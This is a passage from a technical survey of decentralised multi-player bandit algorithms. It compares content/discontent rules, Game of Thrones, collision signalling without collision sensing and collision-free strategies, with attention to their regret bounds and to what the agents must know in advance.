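for allocation a, which is lowest where welfare is highest. For general discontent it is cm. Because c exceeds N, that is always higher, so the agents don't stay discontent. A known theorem on Markov chains then says that, as ε goes to zero, the process spends almost all its time in the states with the lowest total.

One example is a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents get 1/2 each if both cooperate and 1/3 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2/3 and leaves the other with nothing. Mutual cooperation has a welfare of 1 and every other outcome 2/3, so the rule favours cooperation even though each agent would gain by defecting. The agents cooperate about 61% of the time with ε = 0.01 and about 77% with ε = 0.001. But with c = 2, the value in the example, the smaller ε also raises the average stay in one outcome from about 5,000 rounds to 500,000, so the long-run proportions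 take much longer to appear.

The theorem requires interdependence, which means that for any group of agents, some choice by its members must change the payoff of somebody outside it. In a counterexample with two agents, one earns 1/2 from action A and 1/4 from action B whatever the other does, but the best outcome requires it to choose B. The rule can settle on a worse outcome because the other agent cannot make the first one discontent. The sharing model meets the condition because any agent can change another's share by joining or leaving the resource the other is using.

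Marden and colleagues give no rate of convergence, and their rule assumes that the same allocation always yields the same payoffs. With noisy rewards, content agents would keep seeing payoff changes that no agent had caused.

### Game of Thrones

Bistritz and Leshem (2018), in *Game of Thrones*, adapted the rule to the collision model with heterogeneous values and N at most K. They deal with noise by learning the values first. The game runs in epochs, and epoch j has three phases:

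- For a time proportional to $j^\delta$, the agents choose at random and average their collision-free rewards.
- For another period proportional to $j^\delta$, they follow a version of the content/discontent rule. An agent's payoff is its estimated value for the resource, or zero after a collision, so noise in the rewards no longer matters.
- For a time proportional to $2^j$, each agent uses the resource on which it was most often content.

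The collision model is not interdependent, because two colliding agents receive zero whatever the others do. Bistritz and Leshem therefore never let an agent with a zero payoff become content, so colliding agents move on without others having to disturb them.

They also need a smaller c, which only has to exceed the difference between the sum of the agents' values for their favourite resources and the best welfare. In the earlier example with three agents and three resources, those values add up to 2.0 and the best welfare is 1.55, so any c above 0.45 works, while the original rule requires more than 3. With ε = 0.01 and c = 3, a content agent would experiment once in a million rounds. With c at about 1.4, the value Bistritz and Leshem used in simulations, it would experiment about once in 630 rounds.

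For a small enough ε and a large enough T, regret is $O((\log T)^{1+\delta})$. The agents do not know N, the horizon or the gap. If they had bounds on the gap and on how fast the process settles, they could set δ to zero and regret would be logarithmic. Because N is at most K, they can choose a safe c without knowing N. When values are at most 1, c = K is enough.

Exploitation phases double in length each epoch, so the chance of choosing the wrong allocation in epoch j has to fall faster than $2^{-j}$. This requires the number of observations to grow slightly faster than j. An earlier version of the algorithm made each middle phase that long, which gave a regret of $(\log T)^{2+\delta}$. The later version combines the counts from the most recent half of the epochs. Together, about j/2 phases of length $j^\delta$ provide enough observations, which reduces the regret to $(\log T)^{1+\delta}$.

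The rewards must have a continuous distribution, so that a zero always indicates a collision. Otherwise, the agents need collision information. In 100 simulated games with the three-agent example, every exploitation phase after the second epoch used the best allocation. Regret was between 400 and 700 times $\log_2 T$, or about 8,000 to 14,000 after a million rounds. As the comparison with BEACON showed, agents that signal by colliding can do far better, but they must be able to recognise collisions.

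### Crowding up to a limit

In *Decentralized Heterogeneous Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Zero Rewards on Collisions*, Magesh and Veeravalli (2019) let agents that share a resource still receive a reward. The reward can depend on the agent, the resource and the load in any way, as long as it is zero for everybody once the load exceeds a known limit L. The number of agents can then be anything from L to KL. The agents don't know the horizon or the gap. Regret is again $O((\log T)^{1+\delta})$ if the best allocation is unique and ε is small enough.

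When agents outnumber resources, this algorithm also needs labels from 1 to N, which the agents use to count themselves. Suppose six agents share three resources, each with a limit of two agents. Agents 2 and 3 take the first resource, 4 and 5 the second, and 6 the third. Agent 1 visits each in turn and receives zero payoff on the first two, which shows that two groups are full. It then joins the incomplete group on one resource, and members of a full group join them one by one until the payoff drops to zero. Here the payoff drops when the first member joins, so the incomplete group has one member and N is six. Agent 1 then communicates N to the others by causing zero payoffs at agreed times.

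The labels also let agents form groups of every size up to L and try each resource together, so each agent learns its payoff at every load without assuming a formula such as μ/ℓ. During the content/discontent phase, an agent stays on its chosen resource for a block of rounds, averages its rewards and finds the load that best fits the average. The blocks are long enough that the chance of misjudging the load is at most $\varepsilon^c$. These errors are then no more common than deliberate experiments, and Magesh and Veeravalli show that they don't change the favoured allocation.

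Magesh and Veeravalli say their method suits small systems, because the gap tends to shrink as a system grows. In their simulations of six agents, regret grew more slowly than T with either six or three resources.

### Estimate, Negotiate, Exploit

The algorithm of Leshem and colleagues doesn't need labels or a limit on crowding. The agents know that users of a resource split its value equally. They also know the number of resources $K$ and an upper bound $U_{\max}$ on the values. They share a clock but don't know the horizon.

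**Estimation** takes (K + 1)j rounds in epoch j. All agents use resource 1 for j rounds, then resource 2, and so on through resource K. Each agent averages its shares of each resource over all epochs so far. In the last j rounds, the agents join resource 1 at random to estimate the number of agents, $\hat N$, as described earlier. Each agent then estimates a resource's payoff at load ℓ by multiplying its average share when all agents use that resource by $\hat N/\ell$.

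**Negotiation** consists of $j^{1+\delta/3}$ blocks of $j^{1+\delta/3}$ rounds each. Everyone starts discontent. At the start of a block, a content agent keeps its resource with probability $1-\varepsilon^c$ and moves to each of the others with probability $\varepsilon^c/(K-1)$, while a discontent agent picks each resource with probability 1/K. The agent stays there for the whole block, averages its rewards, finds the load whose estimated payoff is closest, and takes that payoff as $\hat u$. A content agent whose resource and $\hat u$ have not changed stays content. Any other agent becomes content with probability

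$$\varepsilon^{U_{\max}-\hat u}$$

and discontent otherwise.

**Exploitation** lasts $2^j$ rounds. Each agent uses the resource it visited most often in the last part of the negotiation, for example the second half.

The table gives the lengths for two resources and δ = 1, ignoring rounding.

| Epoch | Estimation | Negotiation | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 73 | 32 |
| 10 | 30 | 464 | 1,024 |
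| 20 | 60 | 2,947 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 90 | 8,689 | 1.07 billion |

### Why the regret is polylogarithmic

If the game reaches epoch J, the earlier exploitation phases have already taken $2^J-2$ rounds. J is therefore at most $\log_2(T+2)$.

The proof assumes that the agents earn nothing while they estimate and negotiate, which costs them at most $NU_{\max}$ per round. Over all epochs, this adds up to

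$$NU_{\max}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big[(K+1)\,j+j^{2+2\delta/3}\Big].$$

The first part grows as $J^2$. The second grows as $J^{3+2\delta/3}$, since summing a power of j raises its exponent by one. Leshem and colleagues round this exponent up to $3+\delta$, the one in the theorem.

An exploitation phase causes regret only if the agents have settled on the wrong allocation. If that happens with probability $P_j$ in epoch j, the expected loss is at most $NU_{\max}2^jP_j$. The proof shows that $P_j$ is of order $\exp(-j^{1+\delta/4})$ or smaller. Then

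$$2^j\exp\!\big(-j^{1+\delta/4}\big)\le\left(\frac2e\right)^j,$$

so each epoch adds at most a constant, and J epochs add O(log T). The terms in fact shrink so quickly that their sum stays bounded, but the negotiation phases contribute far more in any case.

Three kinds of error contribute to $P_j$: the agents may have the wrong count, have inaccurate values, or misread the load in some block. The first two become very unlikely as $j$ increases, because the number of samples grows as $j^2$. The chance of misreading a block falls exponentially in its number of samples, $j^{1+\delta/3}$, and summing over all blocks and agents hardly changes this.

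The third possibility is that the negotiation ends before the process has come close to its long-run proportions. Let τ be its mixing time in blocks, which is roughly how long it takes to forget where it started, and let α be the share of the negotiation in which agents count their visits. If the best allocation takes up more than two thirds of the time in the long run, the probability of this error is at most a constant times

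$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha\,j^{1+\delta/3}}{1728\,\tau}\right).$$

For any fixed τ, this eventually falls faster than $2^{-j}$, which is why the algorithm needs a positive δ. But with δ = 1 and α = 1/2, it takes about 14 billion epochs even if τ is a single block. Lengthening every negotiation by a constant factor would help, but the right factor depends on τ, which the agents don't know.

Leshem and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that the exponent could fall to 2 + δ. If agents combined their counts across epochs, as in Game of Thrones, they would need only $j^{\delta/3}$ blocks per negotiation. Each block would still last $j^{1+\delta/3}$ rounds, so the total length would grow as $J^{2+2\delta/3}$. Magesh and Veeravalli remove one more power of log T by keeping the block length fixed, but choosing that length requires knowing how much payoffs differ between loads.

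| | Payoff on a shared resource | Agents need in advance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Thrones | zero | suitable ε and c | $(\log T)^{1+\delta}$ |
| Magesh and Veeravalli | any, but zero above load L | L, suitable ε and block length, labels if N > K | $(\log T)^{1+\delta}$ |
| Estimate, Negotiate, Exploit | equal split | suitable ε, upper bound on N | $(\log T)^{3+\delta}$ |

### What "unknown N" means here

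The agents in Estimate, Negotiate, Exploit estimate N, but they also need a c greater than N before the first negotiation. K puts no limit on N here, so the agents must be given an upper bound on N. Magesh and Veeravalli can use any c above KL, because their limit on crowding also limits the number of agents. In the algorithm of Leshem and colleagues, each agent could perhaps set c to $\hat N+1$ in every epoch, since the proof already treats an epoch with a wrong count as a failure, but the paper doesn't propose this.

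The parameter ε is a bigger problem. The theorem guarantees that for some value of ε, the best allocation takes up more than two thirds of the time in the long run. How small ε must be depends on the gap, which the agents don't know. If ε is too large, the agents may keep settling on a worse allocation, and regret is then linear. Leshem and colleagues note that Magesh and Veeravalli can choose ε because a limit on crowding gives them a lower bound on the gap. Leshem and colleagues attribute their own worse rate to the lack of such a bound. They found values between 0.001 and 0.1 satisfactory in practice.

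*Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2025) derives an explicit condition on ε for a related algorithm. Agents choose actions at random, and each broadcasts one bit per round, which is 1 with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$. Each agent counts how often it used each action in rounds when everybody sent a 1, then commits to the most frequent one. The allocations in those rounds follow the same proportions as under the content/discontent rule. With A possible allocations, if the best beats the next by g, ε must be slightly below $A^{-1/g}$. For four agents, two resources and g = 0.1, this bound is about $10^{-12}$.

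These agents exchange messages, and their regret is O(log T). But the chance that all four send a 1 is tiny when ε is so small. If the second-best welfare is 1.2, the bound multiplies the logarithm by more than $10^{73}$. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* applies the same one-bit approach to games whose state changes over time, with the aim of finding the best equilibrium.

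 In this 2026 paper, too, the agents send their bits only while they explore.

The third unknown is the mixing time. Leshem and colleagues have no explicit bound for it and say that it can grow like $K^N$, which is 65,536 for 16 agents and two resources. It also depends strongly on ε and c, because the agents must leave one allocation to reach another. With ε = 0.01 and c = 4, if all four agents in a group are content, one of them experiments about once in 25 million blocks. Kiremitci and colleagues tested Marden and colleagues' original rule on a game with ten agents and two actions each. Even with the best ε between 0.00001 and 0.5, the agents spent almost none of the $10^{10}$ rounds at the optimum, and their average welfare was about 11% below the optimal level.

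### Simulations with four agents

Leshem and colleagues first simulated the earlier example of four agents and two servers, worth 1 and 0.24 to every agent. They used ten epochs with ε = 0.01 and c = 4, and made the phases much longer than the basic formulas require. Regret grew roughly as $(\log T)^3$, while it grew linearly under random choice and a selfish version of UCB.

The theorem requires a unique best allocation, so it doesn't cover this game. Leshem and colleagues justify that requirement by assuming that values are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, which makes an exact tie impossible in practice. But with identical agents, the 14 of 16 allocations that use both servers all tie for best. Ties can lower welfare because each agent picks its own most frequent resource for the exploitation phase. If the four agents take equal turns as the only user of the second server,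 each is on the first server three quarters of the time. All four then choose the first server, and welfare falls from 1.24 to 1.

Ties also make the test easy, since agents that each pick a server at random and stay there reach a best allocation with probability 14/16. The negotiations were too short for the argument behind the theorem to apply. The longest had about 108,000 blocks, in which four content agents would make 0.004 deliberate experiments on average.

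In a second test, the values differed between agents. Leshem and colleagues drew 50 random sets of values, with the first server worth between 0.8 and 1 to each agent and the second between 0 and 0.2. They measured efficiency on a scale from 0% for the worst allocation to 100% for the best. Their algorithm reached 93%, random choice 85% and selfish UCB 82%.

The scale makes random choice look good because the worst allocation, with everyone on the second server, is so poor. Agents choosing at random in every round use both servers 14 times out of 16. If putting all four agents on the first server scores about 82%, as selfish UCB does, then the allocations that use both servers must average about 91% to produce the overall 85%. The algorithm's 93% is only slightly higher than that 91%, so its agents learn to use both servers but have little tendency to find the best way of doing so. The rule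 predicts this weak tendency for ε = 0.01, where an allocation is only about 1.26 times as frequent as one whose welfare is 0.05 lower.

### Simulations with sixteen agents

For 16 agents and two resources, Leshem and colleagues added a check for whether everyone is content. After each block, all agents use resource 1 for a while, and then only the content ones do. If any agent is discontent, the content agents receive larger shares in the second phase. The agents count only the blocks after which everyone was content, so they can ignore most of the $2^{32}$ combinations of resources and moods. With 16 agents, a single absence raises each remaining share by only 1/240 of the resource's value, so agents must average over many rounds to detect it.

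Simulations of this version used 200 runs of 24 epochs each, with ε = 0.001, c = 1.1, noise of variance 1 and the shorter negotiations that should give a regret of $(\log T)^{2.5}$. Regret grew almost in proportion to log T, and the agents soon stopped losing reward in the exploitation phases.

The theorem requires c to be greater than 16, so it doesn't apply to these runs. Using such a large c would have been hopeless, since a content agent would experiment with probability below $10^{-48}$ per block. Even with c = 1.1, it is unclear why the agents did so well. If values are at most 1, welfare on two resources is at most 2, and 16 discontent agents all become content in the same block with probability at most $\varepsilon^{14}=10^{-42}$. Leshem and colleagues argue that each agent becomes content on its own within about 1/ε blocks, but a content agent doesn't stay content for long while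 the others keep changing its load.

The count of agents raises a similar question. By the end of the last epoch, each agent had at most 30 million samples per estimation block. For a resource worth 1, the same kind of direct calculation used earlier for four agents shows that telling 16 agents from 17 takes about $10^{14}$ samples, and the bound in the proof requires about $3\times10^{15}$. Even if rewards had no noise, an agent would need more than 40 billion rounds to count correctly with 99% confidence, because who joins is random. After 30 million rounds, the measured ratio would exceed 2 in at least four cases out of ten, and the formula for N would then give no answer.

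Leshem and colleagues do not say whether the agents in these runs estimated N or were given it. The results show that a modified negotiation can work with 16 agents, but they are not evidence that 16 agents can estimate N this way.

### Earlier results with N known

*Performance and Convergence of Multi-user Online Learning* (Tekin and Liu, 2011) studies a simpler version in which all agents value a channel equally, but interference can reduce their payoff in a more general way than an equal split. It covers three cases that differ in what the agents know.

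Tekin and Liu consider agents that know neither N nor how interference works, and cannot tell a poor channel from a crowded one. The agents all run Exp3, which picks channels at random with weights that rise exponentially with past rewards. They converge to equilibria in which nobody randomises, but these may be worse than the best allocation, as is the equilibrium with everyone on the first server.

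Tekin and Liu's methods for reaching the best allocation assume that the agents know N. If rewards are random, agents must also be able to find out how many share their channel, and regret then grows more slowly than T. If each channel's quality is constant and interference always lowers the payoff, the agents find the best allocation in finite time without any communication. Leshem and colleagues don't require agents to know N exactly, and they allow values to differ between agents. However, they assume that crowding follows the equal-split formula, which Tekin and Liu's agents do not need to know.

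## What if an agent sees only its own reward?

In the collision model, regret can still be logarithmic when agents see only their own rewards, even if they know nothing about N or the resources' values. Huang, Combes and Trinh (2022) proved this in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Multi-Player Bandits without Collision Sensing Information* for homogeneous values and agents that know only K and T. As before, the resources are numbered from best to worst, and Δ is the gap $\mu_N-\mu_{N+1}$.

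### Why a zero is ambiguous

Suppose agent 1 always uses a resource that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and agent 2 joins it at random in half of the rounds. Agent 1 then receives 1 with probability 0.4 in each round. An agent alone on a resource that gives 1 with probability 0.4 would see the same distribution of rewards, so agent 1 cannot tell the two cases apart, however long it stays.

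A positive reward, however, proves that the agent was alone. Two agents can therefore detect a collision if both stay on the same resource. They will see only zeros, while a lone agent on a resource worth μ sees s zeros in a row with probability $(1-\mu)^s$. About (log T)/μ rounds bring that probability below 1/T. In a game of a million rounds, the exact number is 20 for a resource worth 0.5 and 1,375 for one worth 0.01.

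### Two UCB agents that never separate

The simplest approach is for each agent to run UCB1 and treat every zero as evidence about the resource. Suppose two agents do this with two resources whose mean rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, trying them in opposite orders in the first two rounds. With probability 0.13, one resource gives both agents a reward of 1 and the other gives both a reward of 0.

Their records are then identical, so UCB1 gives them the same scores and they choose the same resource. Both receive zero, which keeps their records identical, so they collide in every later round too. The zeros eventually give the other resource a higher score, but the agents switch to it together. They lose 1.1 per round, so expected regret is at least about 0.14T.

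The agents could separate only if the two scores tied and they broke the tie at random. In exact arithmetic, a tie never happens here. One resource has given each agent a total reward of 1 and the other has given nothing, so a tie would make log t an algebraic number (a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients). The logarithm of a whole number above 1 is never algebraic. A computer that rounds its scores might still produce a tie.

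Boursier and Perchet proved that selfish UCB has linear regret, but only on computers with infinite precision. According to their survey, nobody has proved it for real computers. Besson and Kaufmann's earlier simulations showed good results on average but apparently linear regret in some runs.

### The first guarantees

*Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information*, by Gábor Lugosi and Abbas Mehrabian, contains the first two algorithms with proven bounds for this setting. Both require agents to know N and T.

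In the first algorithm, the agents begin by choosing at random. Each avoids a collision with probability $(1-1/K)^{N-1}$ on every resource, so collisions shrink all its averages by the same factor, and the agent can divide by that factor to correct them. The agents explore until all of them have found the gap, as described earlier. They then play musical chairs on the N best resources, and each settles where it first receives a positive reward. Regret is

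$$O\left(\frac{NK\log T}{\Delta^2}\right).$$

The agents don't need to know Δ or a lower bound on any value. But the constants are large. With ten resources, four agents, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the analysis implies that exploration would almost certainly take more than four million rounds. Shi, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits with No Collision Information*, simulated the algorithm with a gap of 0.06, and it was still exploring after a million rounds.

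This bound is useless when resources N and N + 1 are equally good. The second algorithm covers that case, but its agents must also know a positive lower bound $\mu_{\text{low}}$ on $\mu_N$. Its regret is

$$O\left(\frac{K^2N\log^2T}{\mu_{\text{low}}}+KN\min\left\{\sqrt{T\log T},\frac{\log T}{\Delta'}\right\}\right).$$

Here Δ′ is the larger of Δ and the smallest nonzero difference between $\mu_N$ and any other value. If two agents face resources worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, then Δ is zero but Δ′ is 0.2. For a fixed $\mu_{\text{low}}$, regret grows at most as $\sqrt{T\log T}$, regardless of the gaps between values.

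The agents need $\mu_{\text{low}}$ to interpret a failed search. An agent that has failed to get a resource to itself doesn't know whether another agent has settled there or the resource rarely gives a reward. It therefore checks whether its earlier average reward there was clearly above $\mu_{\text{low}}$. If so, it concludes that the resource is good but taken. Otherwise, it discards the resource as poor. If agents may leave the game permanently, they don't need $\mu_{\text{low}}$, and regret is $O(KN\sqrt T\log T)$.

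Lugosi and Mehrabian also show how agents can count themselves if they know a lower bound b on the best resource's value. Each agent first measures its average reward from a good resource while everyone chooses at random. Everyone then repeatedly picks a resource at random and stays there for a long block. A positive reward means that the agent was alone for the whole block, so its average reward over the block gives the resource's true value. The first average divided by the second is $(1-1/K)^{N-1}$, from which the agent can calculate N.

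This takes on the order of $K^3\log^2(KT/b)/b^2$ rounds, so regret grows with the square of $\log T$ rather than with $\log T$ itself. With ten resources, b = 0.5 and a million-round game, the formulas give about 100 billion rounds of counting, compared with 159 for agents that observe their collisions and hop.

### Sending bits over a noisy resource

Agents can still signal by colliding, as they do when collisions are announced, but each bit takes longer. The sender transmits a 1 by colliding with the receiver, which always gives zero reward, so a 1 always arrives correctly. The sender transmits a 0 by staying away, and the receiver may mistake this for a 1 if the resource happens to give zero reward. Engineers call a channel with errors in only one direction a Z-channel.

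The simplest remedy is to repeat each bit and have the receiver read it as 0 if any reward is positive. In simulations by Shi and colleagues, where the worst resource was worth 0.3, a bit needed 53 repetitions to bring the error rate down to 1/T. Using only 35 reduced regret by 20% without visible harm. With 25, errors began to add to the regret, and with 15, regret rose rapidly.

Repetition alone doesn't give logarithmic regret. SIC-MMAB's messages get longer and more numerous as T grows, so if every bit also takes on the order of log T rounds, communication contributes regret of order $\log T\,(\log\log T)^2$. In Boursier and Perchet's alternative, SIC-MMAB2, agents tell each other only which resources they have accepted or rejected. This restores logarithmic regret, but each agent has to explore for itself, so the exploration term again has a factor of N.

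EC-SIC, the algorithm of Shi and colleagues, lets agents share their averages while keeping regret logarithmic. It makes each exploration phase longer by a factor of log T, so the number of phases depends on the gap Δ instead of T. Agents round their averages to a precision based on Δ, which keeps messages at a fixed length. For Δ = 0.1, seven bits are enough. They also protect each message with an error-correcting code, which spreads the information over many rounds, so they need about log T extra rounds per message instead of per bit.

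Write the exploration loss of agents that pool their observations as

$$S_T=\sum_{k>N}\frac{\log T}{\mu_N-\mu_k}.$$

The regret of EC-SIC is then

$$O\left(S_T+\left(\frac{N^2K\log(1/\Delta)}{E}+\frac{NK}{\mu_K}\right)\log T\right),$$

where E is the error exponent, which measures how quickly the chance of misreading a message falls as the code gets longer. It depends on the worst resource, since agents may have to signal there. For SIC-MMAB2, the bound is $O(N\,S_T+NK^2\log T/\mu_K)$.

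Agents running EC-SIC work out N for themselves by taking seats and hopping, but they must know the gap and a positive lower bound on $\mu_K$, the value of the worst resource. Because $\mu_K$ also appears in the denominator of the regret bound, one nearly worthless resource can make the bound too large to be useful, even though no agent should use that resource.

### Agreeing on one good resource

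Huang and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by having agents signal only on a resource that they have all found to be good. They choose this resource by a kind of vote. In phase $p$, agents first choose resources at random for a while, and each accepts those whose average reward is at least $2^{1-p}$. They then vote on the resources one at a time. Agents that reject a resource stay on it throughout its vote, while the others choose at random, so a positive reward from that resource proves that nobody has rejected it. If no resource passes, the agents halve the threshold and try again.

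With high probability, all agents finish this procedure in the same round and agree on a resource worth at least an eighth as much as the best one. They then divide time into blocks of K slots and play musical chairs for the slots, using only that resource. Once every agent has its own slot, they hop through the slots as SIC-MMAB's agents hop through resources, and each learns its rank and N.

From then on, they explore together and report to a leader, again signalling only on the chosen resource. If it is worth $\tilde\mu$, a bit takes about $(\log T)/\tilde\mu$ rounds. Each round loses at most $N\mu_1$, and $\mu_1$ is at most $8\tilde\mu$. The loss per bit is therefore at most about 8N log T, and the resource's value cancels. Total regret is

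$$O\left(S_T+K^2N\log T+KN^2\log^2(1/\Delta)\log T\right).$$

The next table compares the bounds for ten resources, four agents and a million rounds, with all constants set to 1. The four best resources are worth 0.6 each and the other six 0.5 each. In the last column, one of those six is worth 0.01 instead. For EC-SIC, E is set to $\mu_K$, which favours EC-SIC when messages are several bits long.

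| | Agents know, besides K and T | Bound, worst resource 0.5 | Bound, worst resource 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugosi and Mehrabian, first algorithm | N | 55,000 | 55,000 |
| Lugosi and Mehrabian, second algorithm | N, lower bound on $\mu_N$ | 133,000 | 133,000 |
| SIC-MMAB2 | lower bound on $\mu_K$ | 14,000 | 555,000 |
| EC-SIC | Δ, lower bound on $\mu_K$ | 12,000 | 565,000 |
| Huang and colleagues | – | 18,000 | 18,000 |

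Simulations by Huang and colleagues show the same effect. With two agents, five resources and 100,000 rounds, SIC-MMAB2 and EC-SIC never began exploring when the worst resource was worth 0.001. EC-SIC's opening stage alone would take about 173,000 rounds. The new algorithm's regret hardly changed when the worst resource's value did.

Sending reports accounts for about two thirds of its 18,000, and Boursier and Perchet single out this part as something to reduce. The exploration sum $S_T$ is only 829 in the first case. A central planner's regret is of that order, but Huang and colleagues do not know whether agents that see only their own reward can match it.

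### Collisions that still pay, and resources with room for several

The vote works only if a positive reward rules out a collision. *An Instance-Dependent Analysis for the Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and Jordan, 2021) uses a model in which colliding agents receive random rewards whose average is unknown but no higher than the worst resource's value. A single positive reward can then come from a collision, so agents have to compare averages.

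The agents rotate through the resources without colliding until their estimates separate the resources into a better and a worse group. Agent 1 then occupies the best-looking resource for a long time, and the others notice that the resource's average reward has dropped. Because agents detect the split at slightly different times, they start signalling and listening only at checkpoints agreed in advance, spaced far enough apart that everyone is ready. The main term of the regret is $N(K-N)K^2\log T/\Delta$, about 330,000 in the example above. The agents must know N and have labels.

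*Meet Me at the Arm* (Hu and Pacchiano, 2025) extends this kind of signalling to resources with unknown capacities. Everyone on a resource receives a full reward if the number of agents there is within its capacity, and zero otherwise. The agents test capacities by visiting resources in groups of different sizes. Agent 1 signals by staying on a good resource, which leaves room for one fewer of the other agents, so the resource's capacity appears to fall.

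Let V be the smallest number of top resources that can hold all the agents. For five agents and capacities of 2, 2 and 3 on the three best resources, V is 3. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is of order log(1/δ) times a polynomial in N and K, divided by the smaller of the two gaps on either side of resource V. As with musical chairs, setting δ near 1/T makes expected regret logarithmic. These agents also have labels and know N. Hu and Pacchiano say that, as far as they know, lower bounds specific to reward-only feedback remain open.

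### Avoiding collisions altogether

Agents can also try never to collide, so that they don't need to recognise collisions from their rewards. This is difficult because their estimates always differ a little. Suppose agent 1 takes the best of three resources and agent 2 takes the second-best. If the top two, A and B, are nearly equal, agent 1 may rank A first while agent 2 ranks it second, and both choose A.

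Assigning each agent a fixed resource in every pair solves that problem but creates another. Suppose agent 1 takes A and agent 2 takes B when A and B are the best pair. When two pairs are nearly tied, the agents may disagree about which is best, so the agent holding the resource common to both pairs should keep it. The table shows the assignments as the values change and the best pair changes from A and B to other pairs and back.

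| Best pair | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B |
| A and C | A | C |
| B and C | B | C |
| A and B again | B | A |

The agents have swapped places and must swap back at some point. They can do this safely by using the third resource, C. Agent 2 moves from A to C, agent 1 moves from B to A, and agent 2 moves from C to B. In a map of all possible estimates, each intermediate arrangement becomes a narrow strip in which one agent deliberately uses C although A and B are better. If the strips are wider than the likely disagreement between the agents' estimates, the agents are in the same region or neighbouring ones, and agents in neighbouring regions don't collide.

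Bubeck and Budzinski (2020), in *Coordination without communication*, found a collision-free strategy of this kind for two agents and three resources, with regret $O(\sqrt{T\log T})$. If the true values fell inside a strip that never moved or narrowed, the agents would lose reward in every round. The agents therefore place the strips at random, using shared randomness, which is a random source they can all observe, such as the weather.

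Suppose the values span a range r. When the true values lie in a strip, each agent loses at most r per round. The chance of this is of order w/r, where w is the strips' width, so each agent's expected loss per round is of order w. Since w shrinks like $\sqrt{(\log T)/t}$ as estimates improve, summing over T rounds gives a total of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$.

Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke (2020), in *Cooperative and Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit*, extended the idea to any number of agents and resources. They replaced the geometric map with a decision tree that repeatedly splits the undecided resources into better and worse groups. An agent whose estimates are too close to a split stops there and uses a provisional assignment, chosen so that it cannot clash with those one step away in the tree. With probability at least 1 − 1/T, the agents never collide, and their expected regret is

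$$O\left(NK^{11/2}\sqrt{T\log T}\right).$$

Doubling the number of resources multiplies this bound by 45. With ten resources and a constant of 1, the bound exceeds NT, the most the agents could lose, until T reaches about three trillion. *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* gives an algorithm for arbitrarily changing rewards that also covers random ones. It reduces the factor in K to $\sqrt K$, ignoring logarithms, but relies on agents colliding to signal to each other.

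In the colouring strategy, each region's colour stands for an assignment. Agents must have labels and know N and T. They could not learn N while following the strategy, because an agent that never collides cannot detect the others from its rewards.

### What agents lose by never signalling

In *The Pareto Frontier of Instance-Dependent Guarantees in Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits*, Liu and Sellke (2022) asked whether agents that cannot signal can achieve regret of order 1/Δ, ignoring powers of log T and factors in N and K. In their model, a colliding agent earns nothing but still sees the reward the resource would have given, so collisions carry no information.

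They found that agents can have such a guarantee for one chosen gap, but not for two widely separated gaps at once. Their algorithm, which extends the colouring strategy, takes a decreasing sequence of gaps from $\Delta_0=1$ to $\Delta_J=1/\sqrt T$. For any gap between $\Delta_{j+1}$ and $\Delta_j$, its regret is at most of order

$$\frac{NK^6\log^2(KT)}{\Delta_j\,\Delta_{j+1}}.$$

They also proved that for every algorithm there is some such sequence for which its worst-case regret is at least of order $1/(\Delta_j\Delta_{j+1}\log T)$. The proof uses the same full circle as the table above, at several scales. Ignoring N, K and logarithms, two possible choices for a million rounds are:

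| Sequence of gaps | Regret, gap above 0.1 | Regret, gap from 0.001 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1, 0.1, 0.001 | 10 | 10,000 |

Adding 0.1 to the sequence makes regret a hundred times smaller for large gaps and ten times larger for small ones. Liu and Sellke therefore advise against optimising for large gaps unless one is confident that the gap is large. A sequence with many closely spaced values gives regret of about 1/Δ² for every gap. With reward-only feedback, agents can do better than this by using a long run of zeros to send a message, which is how the algorithm of Huang and colleagues achieves 1/Δ regret without knowing the gap.

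## What can be guaranteed when resource quality changes arbitrarily?

If rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, no algorithm can guarantee logarithmic regret, but agents in the collision model can still achieve regret of about √T. Chenyu Gan proved in October 2026 that they can do so even when they see only their own rewards, if they know N and T and have labels from the start.

Most of the algorithms described so far rely on each resource having a fixed average value, and some stop learning once they have estimated it. Alatur, Levy and Krause (2019), in *Multi-Player Bandits: The Adversarial Case*, simulated what can go wrong when these values change. Four agents shared eight resources for 240,000 rounds. Four resources were initially worth 0.9 and the others 0.7, but one of the better resources fell to 0.1 after a quarter of the game and another after a third. The musical chairs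 algorithm stops learning after 3,000 rounds in this test, so two agents stay on the resources that fell. By direct calculation, their regret is about 176,000, and it would keep growing linearly in a longer game.

### The adversary and the benchmark

Theorists model arbitrary change as an adversary who chooses a reward $r_t(k)$ between 0 and 1 for every resource k in every round t. The adversary need not be hostile. The word only means that a guarantee must hold for every possible sequence of rewards. An oblivious adversary chooses the whole sequence before the game starts. Regret is then

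$$R(T)=\max_{S}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k\in S}r_t(k)-\mathbb{E}[\text{total reward of the agents}],$$

where S can be any set of N distinct resources.

The set S stays the same for the whole game because no algorithm could compete with a set that changes every round. Suppose a fair coin decides in each round which of two resources pays 1 and which pays 0. Over T rounds, a single agent earns T/2 on average whatever it does, while always choosing the resource that pays 1 would earn T.

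The same game shows why regret cannot be logarithmic. By chance, one of the two resources will end with a total reward above T/2, on average by about 0.4√T, or 400 in a million rounds. Any algorithm therefore has at least this much regret on some sequence of coin flips. Under the earlier definition, which compares average values, regret here would be zero because the two resources are equally good. With N agents, even a central planner has a worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{NKT}$.

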